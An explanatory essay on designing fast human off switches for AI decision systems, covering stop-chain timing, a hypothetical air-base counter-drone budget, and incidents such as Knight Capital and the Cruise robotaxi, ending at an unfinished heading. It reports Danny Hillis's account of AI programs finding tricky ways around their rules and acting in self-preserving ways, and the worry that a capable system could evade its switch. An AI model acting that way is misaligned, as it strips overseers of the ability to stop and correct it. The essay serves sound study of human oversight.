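# Designing a fast human off switch for AI decision systems

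## What an off switch for an AI decision system has to do

An off switch for an AI decision system is any means that lets a person quickly end the system's ability to act. People need one wherever software containing an AI model acts faster than they can approve each action, as in air defence, share trading or running computer networks. Much of the vocabulary comes from the US Department of Defense (now the Department of War), which has had a written policy on autonomous weapons since 2012 and an off-switch principle for all its AI since 2020.

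The switch may be a button, a software command or a relay that opens a circuit. Whether using it prevents harm depends mostly on how much time is left, what the machinery does once the AI no longer controls it, whether the stop signal arrives, and whether anyone noticed that a decision was wrong.

### The model and the system around it

By itself, an AI model only takes in data and returns an output, such as a label, a score, a line of text or a recommended move. Engineers connect it to ordinary software, which checks the output against some rules, turns it into a command and sends the command to a machine. The term "AI decision system" covers the model and the software, links and machinery that turn its outputs into actions. The Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*, a supporting paper by a panel of outside technology experts who advised the Pentagon, similarly uses "AI system" for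 any larger system that may have an AI component.

In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) similarly describes newer AI agents as language models combined with sensors, tools, login credentials, cloud infrastructure and human users. With these connections, an error that would otherwise only have misinformed a reader can lead the agent to sell off a portfolio or erase a filesystem.

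Because the model is only one part of the system, shutting it down is neither necessary nor sufficient for a stop. A launch command the model has already sent will still reach the launcher if someone shuts the model down a second later. A crew can also disconnect the launcher and leave the model running, which may be the better choice if its tracking display is still useful.

The board also distinguished AI from autonomy. Pave Tiger and Seek Spinner, two American anti-radar drones that the Pentagon cancelled in the 1980s, would count as autonomous weapons under its policy although they contained no AI. The Navy's Sea Hunter, a submarine-hunting vessel, can carry AI but has no weapons. For the design of an off switch, a system's ability to act without human approval matters more than how advanced its software is. A crude model connected to a launcher needs a fast switch, unlike an advanced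 model that only writes reports.

### Three arrangements for the people involved

How much an off switch matters depends on what happens when the people in charge do nothing.

| Arrangement | Pentagon's category | Common phrase | If nobody does anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each action | Semi-autonomous | Human in the loop | The system does not act |
| Supervised mode | Operator-supervised autonomous | Human on the loop | The system acts |
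| No person involved after activation | Autonomous | Human out of the loop | The system acts, and nobody is in a position to stop it |

These categories depend mainly on the human operator's role in choosing and engaging targets, and hardly at all on how sophisticated the weapon is (US Congressional Research Service, 2026). In supervised mode, operators can monitor a weapon's engagement and halt it, according to the agency's *Defense Primer* (2024).

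The Pentagon's current definition of an autonomous weapon, which DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reproduces, covers any weapon that can select and engage targets without further input after activation. This includes supervised weapons, which are designed to let an operator override them. Under this definition, only the off switch separates a supervised weapon from a fully autonomous one, so a supervised weapon whose switch does not work is fully autonomous in practice.

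Among older supervised weapons, the policy group ARI lists the Phalanx gun, the Navy's Aegis combat system and the Army's Patriot missile batteries, all of which can engage targets under defined conditions without a person triggering each shot. They run on fixed IF-THEN rules, so engineers can trace why an input produced a shot. Engineers often cannot do this with a trained model, and its behaviour outside its training conditions is hard to predict.

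Whether an operator is in the loop or on the loop is often a matter of policy, which a commander or a ministry can change without modifying the hardware. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. It can carry out an entire mission on its own, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on the loop". But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final call on each target, which puts the operator in the loop.

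The current trend seems to be towards supervised mode. Bloomberg reporters reviewed the US targeting doctrine of April 2026 and found that it describes a future with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" (*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, carried by NDTV). A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. The two statements are compatible because the doctrine is about the future and the official was describing the present. In mid-2026, the White House told the Pentagon to review its definitions within 90 days.

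### The stop chain

Pressing the switch is one of five steps in the stop chain. Somebody has to notice that a decision looks odd, judge that it is wrong enough to stop, and give the order. The system then has to carry out the order and confirm to the person that it has done so. Every step adds to the stop time, which runs from the moment a suspect decision becomes visible to the moment it can no longer cause harm.

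An off switch can fail because nobody presses it in time, though designers tend to think first of the button and the wiring. Perez describes an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, where a man fell and became caught in the steps shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026. Surveillance video shows riders passing him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and the man died ten days later. The button worked when pressed, but the stop came too late even though the hazard was in plain view and anyone present had the authority to act.

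That was a missed stop, which is a needed stop that did not happen, came too late or did not work. The opposite error is a false stop, one that nobody needed. False stops can also do harm. A sudden halt can throw escalator riders off their feet, and a base can be lost if its air defence shuts down during an attack.

Designers can easily leave out the confirming step. An operator who presses a button and sees no change cannot tell whether to press it again, telephone the launcher crew or warn the pilot. A display that shows only that the order was sent helps little. A useful confirmation comes from the machinery, for example from a sensor showing that the launcher's firing circuit is open.

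Supervised mode depends most on this chain, because a distracted operator lets the action go ahead. When a person must approve each action, a distracted operator or a dead radio link means no action is taken, and the worst result is a lost opportunity.

### Where the demand comes from

The Pentagon's principle on stopping AI systems began with the Defense Innovation Board, then chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. After fifteen months of consultation, the board voted on five principles for military AI at a public meeting at Georgetown University on 31 October 2019. It wanted such systems to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, and the "governable" principle covered stopping them.

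Danny Hillis, a board member and co-founder of the company Applied Invention, pressed the point hardest. He told the meeting that the AI programs he had built found "very tricky ways around the rules I try to put on them", according to Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks ‘off switch’ to keep rogue AI in check*. He said some of that behaviour was in effect self-preserving, which he thought might be among the most dangerous things about such systems. He wanted them to have a reliable off switch that a person or an automatic trigger could activate.

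That morning's draft did not mention people. It called for AI systems able to detect and avoid unintended harm, and to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems" that showed unintended behaviour. Breaking Defense noted that this went beyond an ordinary off switch, because it seemed to require military AI to diagnose its own faults. Board member Milo Medin, a Google vice president, said the draft already allowed a human to do the disengaging, but that Hillis "felt very strongly that the word human should be in there". The board changed the text to "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" and passed it unanimously.

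Accounts of the argument behind that change differ but fit together reasonably well. The Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019) record only that deliberations "swirled around" the off-switch question, mainly among seven members, and that technical difficulties got in the way (Hillis and several others had dialled in). Some members thought the draft left too much to chance, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*. In Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense*, the discussion seemed to be mainly about speed, because a system that a person can always interrupt has to run slowly enough for a person to keep up, which would defeat its purpose in many uses. Adding "human" met Hillis's concern, and adding "or automated" meant the Pentagon didn't have to slow everything down. As a result, an automatic cut-out alone satisfies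 the text. Michael McQuade, the board member who led the project, confirmed afterwards that the wording is neutral on whether a person or a machine controls the switch.

The board also stopped short of requiring that people be able to disable every AI system completely. The military already uses weapons without AI that nobody can turn off or call back after a certain point, such as a shell in flight. The board did not want to hold AI to a stricter standard, according to a footnote in its supporting paper. This is a fair point about weapons in general, but it means the principle allows systems with no usable off switch after launch.

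The Pentagon adopted its own version on 24 February 2020. In the final wording, given in *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, the Department of Defense promises "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". It dropped the phrase "human or automated", so the word Hillis had fought for lasted less than four months. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, attributed most of the changes to lawyers and said the text kept the spirit of the board's proposal, as Navy Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* (2020) reported.

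Civilian rules are often more explicit about the role of people. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a survey of what AI safety researchers should work on, describes several of them. The EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it through a "stop" button. A Chinese framework calls for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" in highly autonomous operations. Singapore's media and technology regulator recommends that kill switches for AI agents run on separate infrastructure that the agent cannot tamper with.

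### The claim that this is ordinary engineering

Medin told reporters at the 2019 meeting that building an off switch for AI would look much like what government and industry already do for standard IT systems. A separate supervising system, perhaps on a dedicated processor, makes sure that the software never does a certain thing. The supervisor doesn't have to contain any AI. It could be conventional software with predictable IF-THEN rules or, in some cases, hardware that makes the forbidden action physically impossible. He compared this to the interrupter gear on old fighter planes, which kept the machine gun from firing while a propeller blade was in the way.

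The reasoning is that a model's output is only data. To become an action, it has to pass through a program that reads it, a message, a cable or radio link, a relay and a motor. People built all of those without AI, and engineers know how to interrupt each one. They can therefore stop a shot without understanding the model or working out why it called a helicopter a drone. The board's supporting paper leans toward the same view, acknowledging that testing machine learning poses new problems but describing safety and unintended consequences as old concerns in systems engineering.

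*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) recommends that a model's output never directly trigger the use of force, and that designers build review and interruption into the system so that safety does not depend on an operator's caution under pressure. For business software, *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) recommends separating the component that proposes an action from those that decide on it and carry it out, so that no single component can turn an error into an action.

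The argument holds only if engineers know every path from output to action and can cut each one. That is easy for a launcher on a single cable but much harder for an agent with passwords to dozens of online services. Medin himself said that cyber operations are more complicated because the systems interlink and their scope is harder to limit than in the physical world. Cutting a path also doesn't stop actions already under way.

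Three objections are more fundamental. Perez argues that stopping a system is more a matter of regulatory design than of engineering, because someone has to decide who may halt it and on what evidence. ARI argues that people who supervise fast machines come to trust them too much and run out of time, so they end up rubber-stamping decisions. The Hillis worry that a capable system might learn to get around the switch also remains, and the board's paper called it "not unreasonable".

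### The running example: an air base and small drones

In a hypothetical example, an air base defends itself against small attack drones with interceptors, small guided aircraft that fly into their targets. An AI decision system follows everything on the base's sensors and assigns an interceptor to each track it classifies as a hostile drone. The need for such defenses is current. In November 2026 the Pentagon reissued guidance meant to speed up its slow approval of counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

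The drone flies at 40 metres per second. The sensors pick it up 4 km out, and it has to be intercepted at least 1 km out, because anything closer endangers the base. The drone covers those 3 km in 75 seconds, so the whole engagement has to fit inside that time.

The AI takes 5 seconds to reach a decision and shows it on the crew's display. A 20-second hold window follows, a deliberate delay in which a person can block the launch. If nobody does, the interceptor launches and flies for 20 seconds, and the crew can still divert it until 3 seconds before impact. With no other delays, the interceptor strikes 45 seconds after the first detection, when the drone is still 2.2 km away. That leaves 30 seconds in reserve.

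The base runs the system in supervised mode. A crew could approve each launch by hand against one drone, but against thirty arriving together the approvals would delay the defence. A 2012 US Department of Defense directive, since replaced by *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), let commanders use human-supervised weapons to defend manned installations against time-critical or saturation attacks, as long as the weapons did not select humans as targets.

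The crew fears that the system will mistake a friendly aircraft for a drone. A light aeroplane or a helicopter on approach may also fly at 40 metres per second (144 km/h), so speed alone will not distinguish it from a drone. Such a mistake would turn a weapon that the base bought to destroy machines against people.

The off switch must prevent any further launch on the AI's authority and turn away interceptors already in the air while there is still time. Blocking a single launch during the hold window stops only one bad decision, and a system that has misread one friendly aircraft may be misreading others. Pressing the switch also leaves the base without its automatic defence when real drones may be on the way.

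## Working out how fast the stop must be

A stop is fast enough if it takes effect before the harm passes a limit set beforehand. Designers therefore need to estimate how quickly harm builds up and decide how much they will accept. Dividing the acceptable harm by the rate gives a time limit, which they split among the steps of the stop chain. Factory engineers already make a very similar calculation with distances.

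### The rule for factory machines

Many industrial presses stand behind a light curtain, a row of light beams that stops the press when someone breaks one of them. The press takes a moment to stop and the person keeps moving during that moment, so the curtain has to stand some way in front of the danger. ISO 13855, the international standard for placing such safeguards, long used this formula:

S = K × T + C

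S is the distance from the curtain to the danger point, K is the speed at which a person approaches, and T is the time from breaking the beam until the press is safe. C is how far a person can reach past the curtain before it reacts. For a curtain that detects a whole body, the sensor manufacturer Keyence's guide *Introduction to Safety Standards* sets K at 1,600 millimetres per second, which is walking speed. It sets C at 850 millimetres, about the length of an arm. If the curtain and the press together take half a second, the curtain must stand 1,600 × 0.5 + 850 = 1,650 millimetres away.

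Engineers can also solve the formula for T. If the workshop has only 1,200 millimetres of floor to spare, T can be at most (1,200 − 850) ÷ 1,600, or about 0.22 seconds, so a press that needs half a second is too slow. When the required distance does not fit the site, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the current edition of the standard, requires engineers to change the design and repeat the calculation.

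The 2024 edition splits the margin C into two parts, one for reach and one for things like measurement error and weakening brakes. When engineers measure T, they take the slowest of ten measurements, as Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* explains. Under the standard, T ends when the risk has fallen to the intended level, which can happen while parts of the machine are still moving. Stop time for an AI system works the same way, so an interceptor counts as stopped once it has turned away and is harmless, even though it is still flying.

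The comparison with a light curtain is limited because a light curtain has no person in its stop chain. The broken beam triggers the brake directly, so T is a fraction of a second and varies little. A stop that depends on somebody noticing and judging a decision takes many seconds, and the time varies with who is on duty and what else is happening.

### From distance to harm

For an AI decision system, the distance in the formula becomes an amount of harm:

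harm = rate × stop time + harm done before anyone could see it

The time limit is then found by subtracting any harm done before the decision became visible from the tolerable harm, and dividing the result by the rate. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), from the Washington think tank CNAS, applies the same idea to weapons. It defines "damage potential" as the damage a failing weapon can do before a person can correct it. This depends on how dangerous the weapon is, the delay before correction, how fast it engages targets, its reach and how much ammunition it carries. By this measure, a supervised weapon can still be very dangerous if it acts much faster than its supervisor can react.

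A weapon's ammunition limits the harm it can do, however slow the stop is. CNAS compares two kinds of radar-hunting weapon with the same targeting flaw. The Harpy, a drone that destroys itself on impact, can hit at most one wrong target. A reusable drone with several missiles could keep hitting wrong targets until it ran out. Identical copies of a system tend to share flaws, so the rate in the formula has to cover every copy in service at once.

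Some harm happens all at once. An interceptor, for example, does no damage to a helicopter until it hits. Designers of such a system cannot choose to tolerate a little harm, so they must decide how often they can accept missing the deadline for stopping it.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because nobody disconnected a faulty program for about 45 minutes. The program, which did not use AI, split customers' orders into smaller ones for the exchanges. These details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the SEC, the US market regulator. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

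Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. The function used to count the shares it had traded and stop once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg, but a technician failed to copy the code to one of the eight servers. When the market opened on 1 August, orders carrying that flag activated the old function on that server, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a working counter. From 212 customer orders it produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

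The loss comes to about $10 million a minute, or $170,000 a second. This is an average, but it is good enough for setting a time limit. In October 2011 Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used test data. If the firm had made that the most it would accept losing to a software fault, the whole stop chain would have had to finish within about 44 seconds.

Every step before the disconnection went badly. From 8:01 that morning until trading began at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails about a "Power Peg disabled" error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not review them. Senior staff saw large positions building up at the opening, but their monitoring tool gave no alarms, did not display the limits and lagged when volume was high.

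The positions were building up in an account with a $2 million limit. At the average rate, the faulty program would have exceeded that limit in less than a second, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The technology staff also had no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. They looked for the fault while the program kept trading, and one attempted repair removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those as well. The rate of harm can therefore rise while staff are trying to stop a system, so a time limit should be based on the highest plausible rate.

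The person watching an AI decision system only has to judge whether its behaviour looks wrong enough to stop it, and can look for the fault afterwards.

Google had the opposite problem when a faulty update took down much of its cloud service in June 2025. Its engineers began work within two minutes and found the cause within ten. But the "red button" that would disable the faulty part was not ready until about 25 minutes after the incident began, and it took until minute 40 to reach every region, according to the company timeline quoted in Congdon's *When Red Buttons Arent Enough* (2025). Preparing and distributing the stop therefore took roughly 30 of the 40 minutes. The update had no feature flag, a setting that would have let engineers turn off that update alone, according to the incident report quoted in TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage*. A time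 budget made beforehand would probably have exposed the weak step at both companies.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to generate an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. They must also be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately, and ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, says a single decision should be enough to do this. The rules don't limit how long a person may take to judge the alert. At Knight's rate of loss, the five seconds alone would have cost about $850,000, and cancelling unexecuted orders does not undo trades already made.

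### A time budget for the air base

At the air base, the time available for a stop starts when the AI announces its decision. The interceptor launches at second 20, and the crew can divert it until second 37.

The budget for an ordinary stop looks like this:

| Step | Time | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The display shows the decision | 1 s | 1 s |
| An operator notices that it looks odd | 6 s | 7 s |
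| The operator judges that it is wrong | 8 s | 15 s |
| The operator presses the switch | 1 s | 16 s |
| The order travels and takes effect | 1 s | 17 s |

These figures are assumed, and the base would have to replace them with measurements from drills. Faster electronics could save at most 2 of the 17 seconds, because the operator accounts for the other 15. Noticing is slow partly because the operator has been watching correct decisions for hours. The table leaves out the confirming step, which adds time only if the first order fails and the crew must try another route.

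On this budget, the median stop takes 17 seconds and arrives 3 seconds before launch. Half of all stops take longer, so the margin is less comfortable than it looks.

### Why the average misleads

Human reaction times bunch together on the fast side and trail off on the slow side. A common way to describe this is a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows the usual bell curve. Suppose that the median is 17 seconds and that 95% of stops take 30 seconds or less. The spread of the logarithm is then

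σ = ln(30 ÷ 17) ÷ 1.645 ≈ 0.345

and the share of stops that take longer than t seconds is

1 − Φ(ln(t ÷ 17) ÷ 0.345)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At t = 20 this gives about 32%, so almost a third of stops come after the interceptor has launched. At t = 37 it gives about 1.2%, so roughly one stop in eighty comes too late to divert it. The mean of this distribution is 18 seconds, still under the 20-second hold window. A designer who compared only the mean with the window would conclude that the crew can stop a launch in time, and would be wrong one time in three.

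The slowest stops matter more than the typical one. If the median stayed at 17 seconds but the 95th percentile were 40 seconds instead of 30, the share of stops too late to divert would rise from 1.2% to nearly 7%. A tired crew could easily cause that change without affecting the median. This is presumably why machine engineers use the slowest of their ten measurements. Ten drills would be too few for the air base, however, because a delay that occurs once in eighty stops would usually not appear in them.

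These percentages also cover only the stops that somebody orders. Decisions that should be stopped but that nobody notices add to the missed stops, however long the window is.

### Choosing the hold window

The most direct way to give people more time is to make the machine wait longer. The table below applies the same distribution to different hold windows, keeping the AI's 5 seconds and the 20-second flight unchanged.

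| Hold window | Stops that come after launch | Stops too late to divert | Distance of interception from the base | Time in reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 94% | 9% | 2.6 km | 40 s |
| 20 s | 32% | 1.2% | 2.2 km | 30 s |
| 30 s | 5% | 0.2% | 1.8 km | 20 s |
| 40 s | 0.7% | 0.02% | 1.4 km | 10 s |
| 50 s | 0.1% | under 0.01% | 1.0 km | none |

A 50-second window uses up the whole 75 seconds. The interceptor would meet the drone exactly at the 1-kilometre line, and any delay would let it through. Most of the benefit of a longer window comes well before 50 seconds. Going from 10 to 20 seconds removes almost eight percentage points of late stops, while going from 40 to 50 seconds removes a few hundredths of a point.

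A longer hold window causes problems sooner than the table suggests, because interceptors can miss. After a miss, the AI needs another 5 seconds to decide and a second interceptor needs 20 seconds to fly, so a second attempt takes 25 seconds. It doesn't need its own hold window, since the crew has already had the whole first engagement to object to that track. A 20-second window leaves the base 30 seconds in reserve, enough for a second shot with 5 seconds to spare, but a 30-second window doesn't leave enough time for one.

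The base therefore keeps the 20-second window. This choice depends heavily on the crew's ability to divert interceptors in flight. If the order to divert fails one time in ten, the share of needed stops that fail rises from 1.2% to about 4.3%. With a 30-second window and the same failure rate, only 0.6% of needed stops would fail, because few would depend on diverting interceptors. If drills show that the link to the interceptors is poor, the base should lengthen the window and give up the second shot, unless its interceptors miss so often that the second shot matters more.

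The window also depends on early detection. With a 20-second window, the engagement takes 45 seconds. The drone covers 1.8 kilometres in that time, so the sensors must detect it at least 2.8 kilometres out. If they first detect it at 2 kilometres, no time is left for a window. Hills or a low approach could easily delay detection that long, so the base must decide beforehand whether the AI may then launch immediately.

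### When no person is fast enough

A Ukrainian crew in the war with Russia had some of the trouble that the example describes, even though its members were flying the interceptors themselves. They shot down one of their own side's attack drones, an American-made Switchblade 600, after mistaking it for an enemy type. Ukrainian jamming had cut the Switchblade's control link, and it was circling near Ukrainian positions. A monitoring system had marked it as hostile. The radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov said that pilots have only seconds to identify a target while commanders demand immediate results, according to Новини Донбасу's *«Вогонь по своїх»* ("Friendly fire").

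In April 2026, ARI proposed that Congress require a human decision window of at least five seconds before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Drawing partly on a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, it argues that people understand almost nothing of a situation in under 3 seconds and gain little after about 7. Five seconds may be enough for someone who is already looking at the right track and only has to say yes or no, but it is far too short for the whole stop chain. Under the air base's distribution, only about one stop in five thousand would arrive within five seconds. ARI describes its figure as a bare minimum and argues that an operator cannot really override the system in 10 seconds or less, as when a Patriot battery shot down an allied Tornado jet in Iraq. Its proposal would also exempt time-critical defensive systems, which could well include the air base's.

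If the system must be stopped faster than people can manage, a human-operated switch can't prevent the first wrong action. CNAS gives the example of a distracted passenger who can grab the wheel of a self-driving car in dense motorway traffic, and calls this "merely the illusion of control". The switch is still worth having because it may prevent later wrong actions, but designers need another way to prevent the first.

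A hold window does this where the machine can wait. A rate limit caps how much the system can do before a person checks it. The EU's trading rules require one that shuts a trading system off after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated member of staff turns it back on. At the air base, a rate limit would do little harm against a single drone but could badly weaken the defence against a raid. If thirty drones appear at 4 kilometres together, a 20-second hold window leaves 30 seconds to launch, so the base needs about one launch a second. A limit of one launch every five seconds would allow seven, and the other 23 drones would get through.

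Without a rate limit, a stop that takes 30 seconds would leave the crew with about ten interceptors to turn round. One operator also could not examine each track during the hold window, since thirty judgements of 8 seconds each take four minutes. In a raid, the crew can realistically judge only whether the system as a whole has gone wrong.

Automatic stops act faster than any person. Perez points out that the safest design is sometimes a machine that halts itself before calling someone, and that certified flight-control systems already override their pilots in some situations. Automatic stops work best where engineers can define what counts as wrong. Knight's engineers could easily have done so, and the SEC criticised the firm for having no control that compared the orders leaving the program with those entering it. It is harder at the air base, because the check would have to tell a helicopter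 from a drone, which is the judgement the AI got wrong. A simple program could still block launches at any aircraft that transmits a friendly identification signal. It would not protect a friendly aircraft with a broken transmitter, and an enemy who learned to copy the signal could use it to switch off the defence.

The remaining option is to leave the decision to a person. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that kill switches and rollbacks may not work at all for agents that take irreversible actions at superhuman speed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* accepts that people cannot approve every step of a long task, and recommends placing human checkpoints according to how risky and reversible each action is. Developers could relax the checkpoints as an agent proves reliable.

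The main objection is that waiting for people defeats the purpose of automation. *Regulating AI Agents* concedes that oversight can undermine an agent's value, which lies in working alone. The US targeting doctrine of April 2026, quoted by NDTV, goes further and says that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". This is a serious argument for a drone raid but a much weaker one for most other decisions, because designers can estimate the value of speed just as they estimate harm. An agent that wants to erase a company's database gains almost nothing by doing it immediately. Waiting for approval might delay the work by an hour, while a wrong deletion may be permanent.

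## Choosing the state the system should stop in

Even a timely stop can do harm if it leaves the system in the wrong condition. Cutting all power to an airliner in flight, for example, would stop the autopilot but probably crash the plane. Designers therefore have to choose a safe state beforehand, meaning what the whole system should be doing after a stop. The EU's AI Act requires that a high-risk system be able to "come to a halt in a safe state", but Perez notes that rules on stopping AI rarely specify what counts as one.

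### How factory machines stop

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories by what happens to the power. The American standard NFPA 79 uses the same categories, as Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* explains.

| Category | What happens | A machine it might suit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors goes off at once | A small conveyor that halts by itself |
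| 1 | The motors brake the machine, then power goes off | A heavy saw blade |
| 2 | The motors halt the machine and stay powered | A robot arm holding up a load |

Category 0 is not always the safest choice, because it cuts the power and leaves nothing to control how the machine comes to rest. Schneider Electric, which makes industrial controls, describes it as an uncontrolled stop. A heavy blade may keep spinning for a long time without power, whereas a motor that still has power can brake it.

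ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, calls for a red button, on a yellow background where practicable, with provisions for testing it and preventing accidental presses. Engineers choose the stop category by assessing the machine's risks. An emergency stop normally ends with the power off, which means category 0 or 1. Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems*, a supplier's guide, describes the emergency stop as a "complementary protective measure", meaning a backup to the main ways of reducing risk. By that reasoning, having an off switch does not justify a dangerous AI decision system.

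Different parts of an AI decision system can need different stop categories. At the air base, interceptors in flight need something like a category 1 stop, because they must keep power until they have flown somewhere harmless. The launcher needs something closer to category 2, since the crew may want to fire it by hand a few seconds later.

### Systems that are safe when idle

For many systems, the safe state is inactivity. A stationary press hurts nobody, and a program that has stopped editing a database does no further damage to it. Engineers can design these systems so that as many faults as possible make them stop, an approach known as fail-safe design. An aircraft in flight or a hospital ventilator has to keep working, so it needs a fallback controller, meaning a simpler controller or a human crew that can take over.

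The same system can move from one group to the other. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) defines a safe state as one that poses an acceptable level of risk for the system's current mode and environment. Its example is an armed weapon, which is unsafe in a warehouse but safe during an engagement. Similarly, an idle air defence makes a base safer on a quiet afternoon, when helicopters are coming and going, but not during a raid.

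The guide recommends that every uncrewed vehicle have an abort function that leads to a safe state, and that the vehicle switch to a preset safe state by itself after a serious fault. In one of its examples, the steering cable on an uncrewed boat snapped, and the boat switched to its preset safe state, which left it spinning until it ran out of fuel. Presumably whoever chose that state assumed the steering would work. The guide suggests that a remote shut-off switch would have been better.

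### The robotaxi that pulled over

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed what happened next from two investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned. The taxi hit her at about 30 km/h, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, with her underneath. A twentieth of a second later it started moving again to pull over, and dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h.

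The car was heading for what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition", a stable stopped condition meant to reduce the risk of a crash. Koopman points out that the term doesn't guarantee minimal risk. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the software decided whether to pull out of traffic or stay put after a collision based on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. It wrongly classed this crash as a sideways one and chose to pull over. Cruise recalled the software on all 950 units and reported that the updated version would have kept the car stationary.

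Each of the two end states suits some crashes. But the choice depended on the car's assessment of what had just happened, which was least reliable immediately after a crash. At the moment of impact, the car's body largely hid the pedestrian from its laser sensors. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds and could see and hear the collision on a slightly delayed feed, but by then the car was already pulling over.

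The car stopped dragging the trapped woman because she caused a wheel to slip, which the software treated as a fault in the car. Otherwise the car might have continued for up to 30 metres. Even after the software responded to the slip, the car slowed gradually and took another three seconds to stop, though the investigators called this response an immediate stop.

Koopman argues that a brief wait for remote staff would have been justified after any collision, despite public pressure to keep streets clear. He suspects that this pressure influenced the design, since Cruise had been heavily criticized for cars that stalled and blocked traffic. His argument seems right for most cases. A system that has just had an accident, or that someone has just stopped because it misjudged something, is poorly suited to choose its own safe state. It should normally take the simplest one available and leave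 any further movement to a person. Exceptions include a car that has stopped on a railway crossing.

### Boats that idled and a boat that moved

Staying put can also be dangerous, as the US Navy found in tests of uncrewed boats off California in 2025. In May, the Navy was trying to launch 30 boats when the boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. The idle boats were a hazard to other vessels in the exercise, and crews towed them to shore overnight, finishing at nine the next morning. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* puts the number that idled at more than a dozen. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, but four sailors warned in a follow-up report that people could die unless someone corrected the software configuration,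 which ran on an Anduril product.

*The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters story carried by Dawn, reports that an uncrewed boat stalled unexpectedly during a test in July. While officials tried to fix the software, a second uncrewed boat hit its side, flew over the deck and landed in the water beyond. A stationary boat may be safe in an empty sea, but this one became an unexpected obstacle to the boats around it. Designers choosing a safe state for one machine have to consider what the machines around it will do.

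On 23 June, an unmanned boat that everyone believed to be inactive accelerated while a support boat was towing it out of harbour. It capsized the support boat and threw the captain into the water, but he escaped without serious injury. A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*) that the unmanned boat had received an "inadvertent command that turned the engine on".

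Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, excerpted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), gives a fuller account. The engine was in neutral and the autonomy mode was off, but an operator on the dock mistakenly sent a message that released the lock on that mode. The software was supposed to keep the boat 80 metres from every other object, which was impossible while the boat was tied to a towboat. The towboat's captain had no way to take control.

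The boat was in neutral with its autonomy off, but a stray message was enough to undo both settings. A safe state should therefore be hard to leave by accident. After the investigation, the Navy's programme added a physical button to block such commands and made the boats display their mode prominently. The Department of Defense guide recommends treating an uncrewed system as unsafe until someone has verified its state, which the towing crews would have had good reason to do.

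### When the route to the safe state is dangerous

A system also has to pass through other states on its way to the safe one. At the Chernobyl nuclear plant on 26 April 1986, the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, which lowers neutron-absorbing rods into the reactor to stop the chain reaction. A length of graphite hung below the absorbing part of most rods, with 1.25 metres of water under it when the rod was fully raised. As the rods came down, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so the reaction there sped up at first. The rods needed 18 seconds to go all the way in, according to the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992).

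Alarms for a power surge came on three seconds after the button press. Nuclear Engineering International reports that experts still disagree over whether the rods started the runaway or whether boiling at the bottom of the core had already begun it. Either way, the shutdown made the bottom of the core more reactive just when it was least stable. The size of the effect depended on how the reactor was running, so a test under ordinary conditions could easily have missed it. Designers need to work out what a stop does in the abnormal conditions in which somebody is likely to use it.

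### Four things a stop can do

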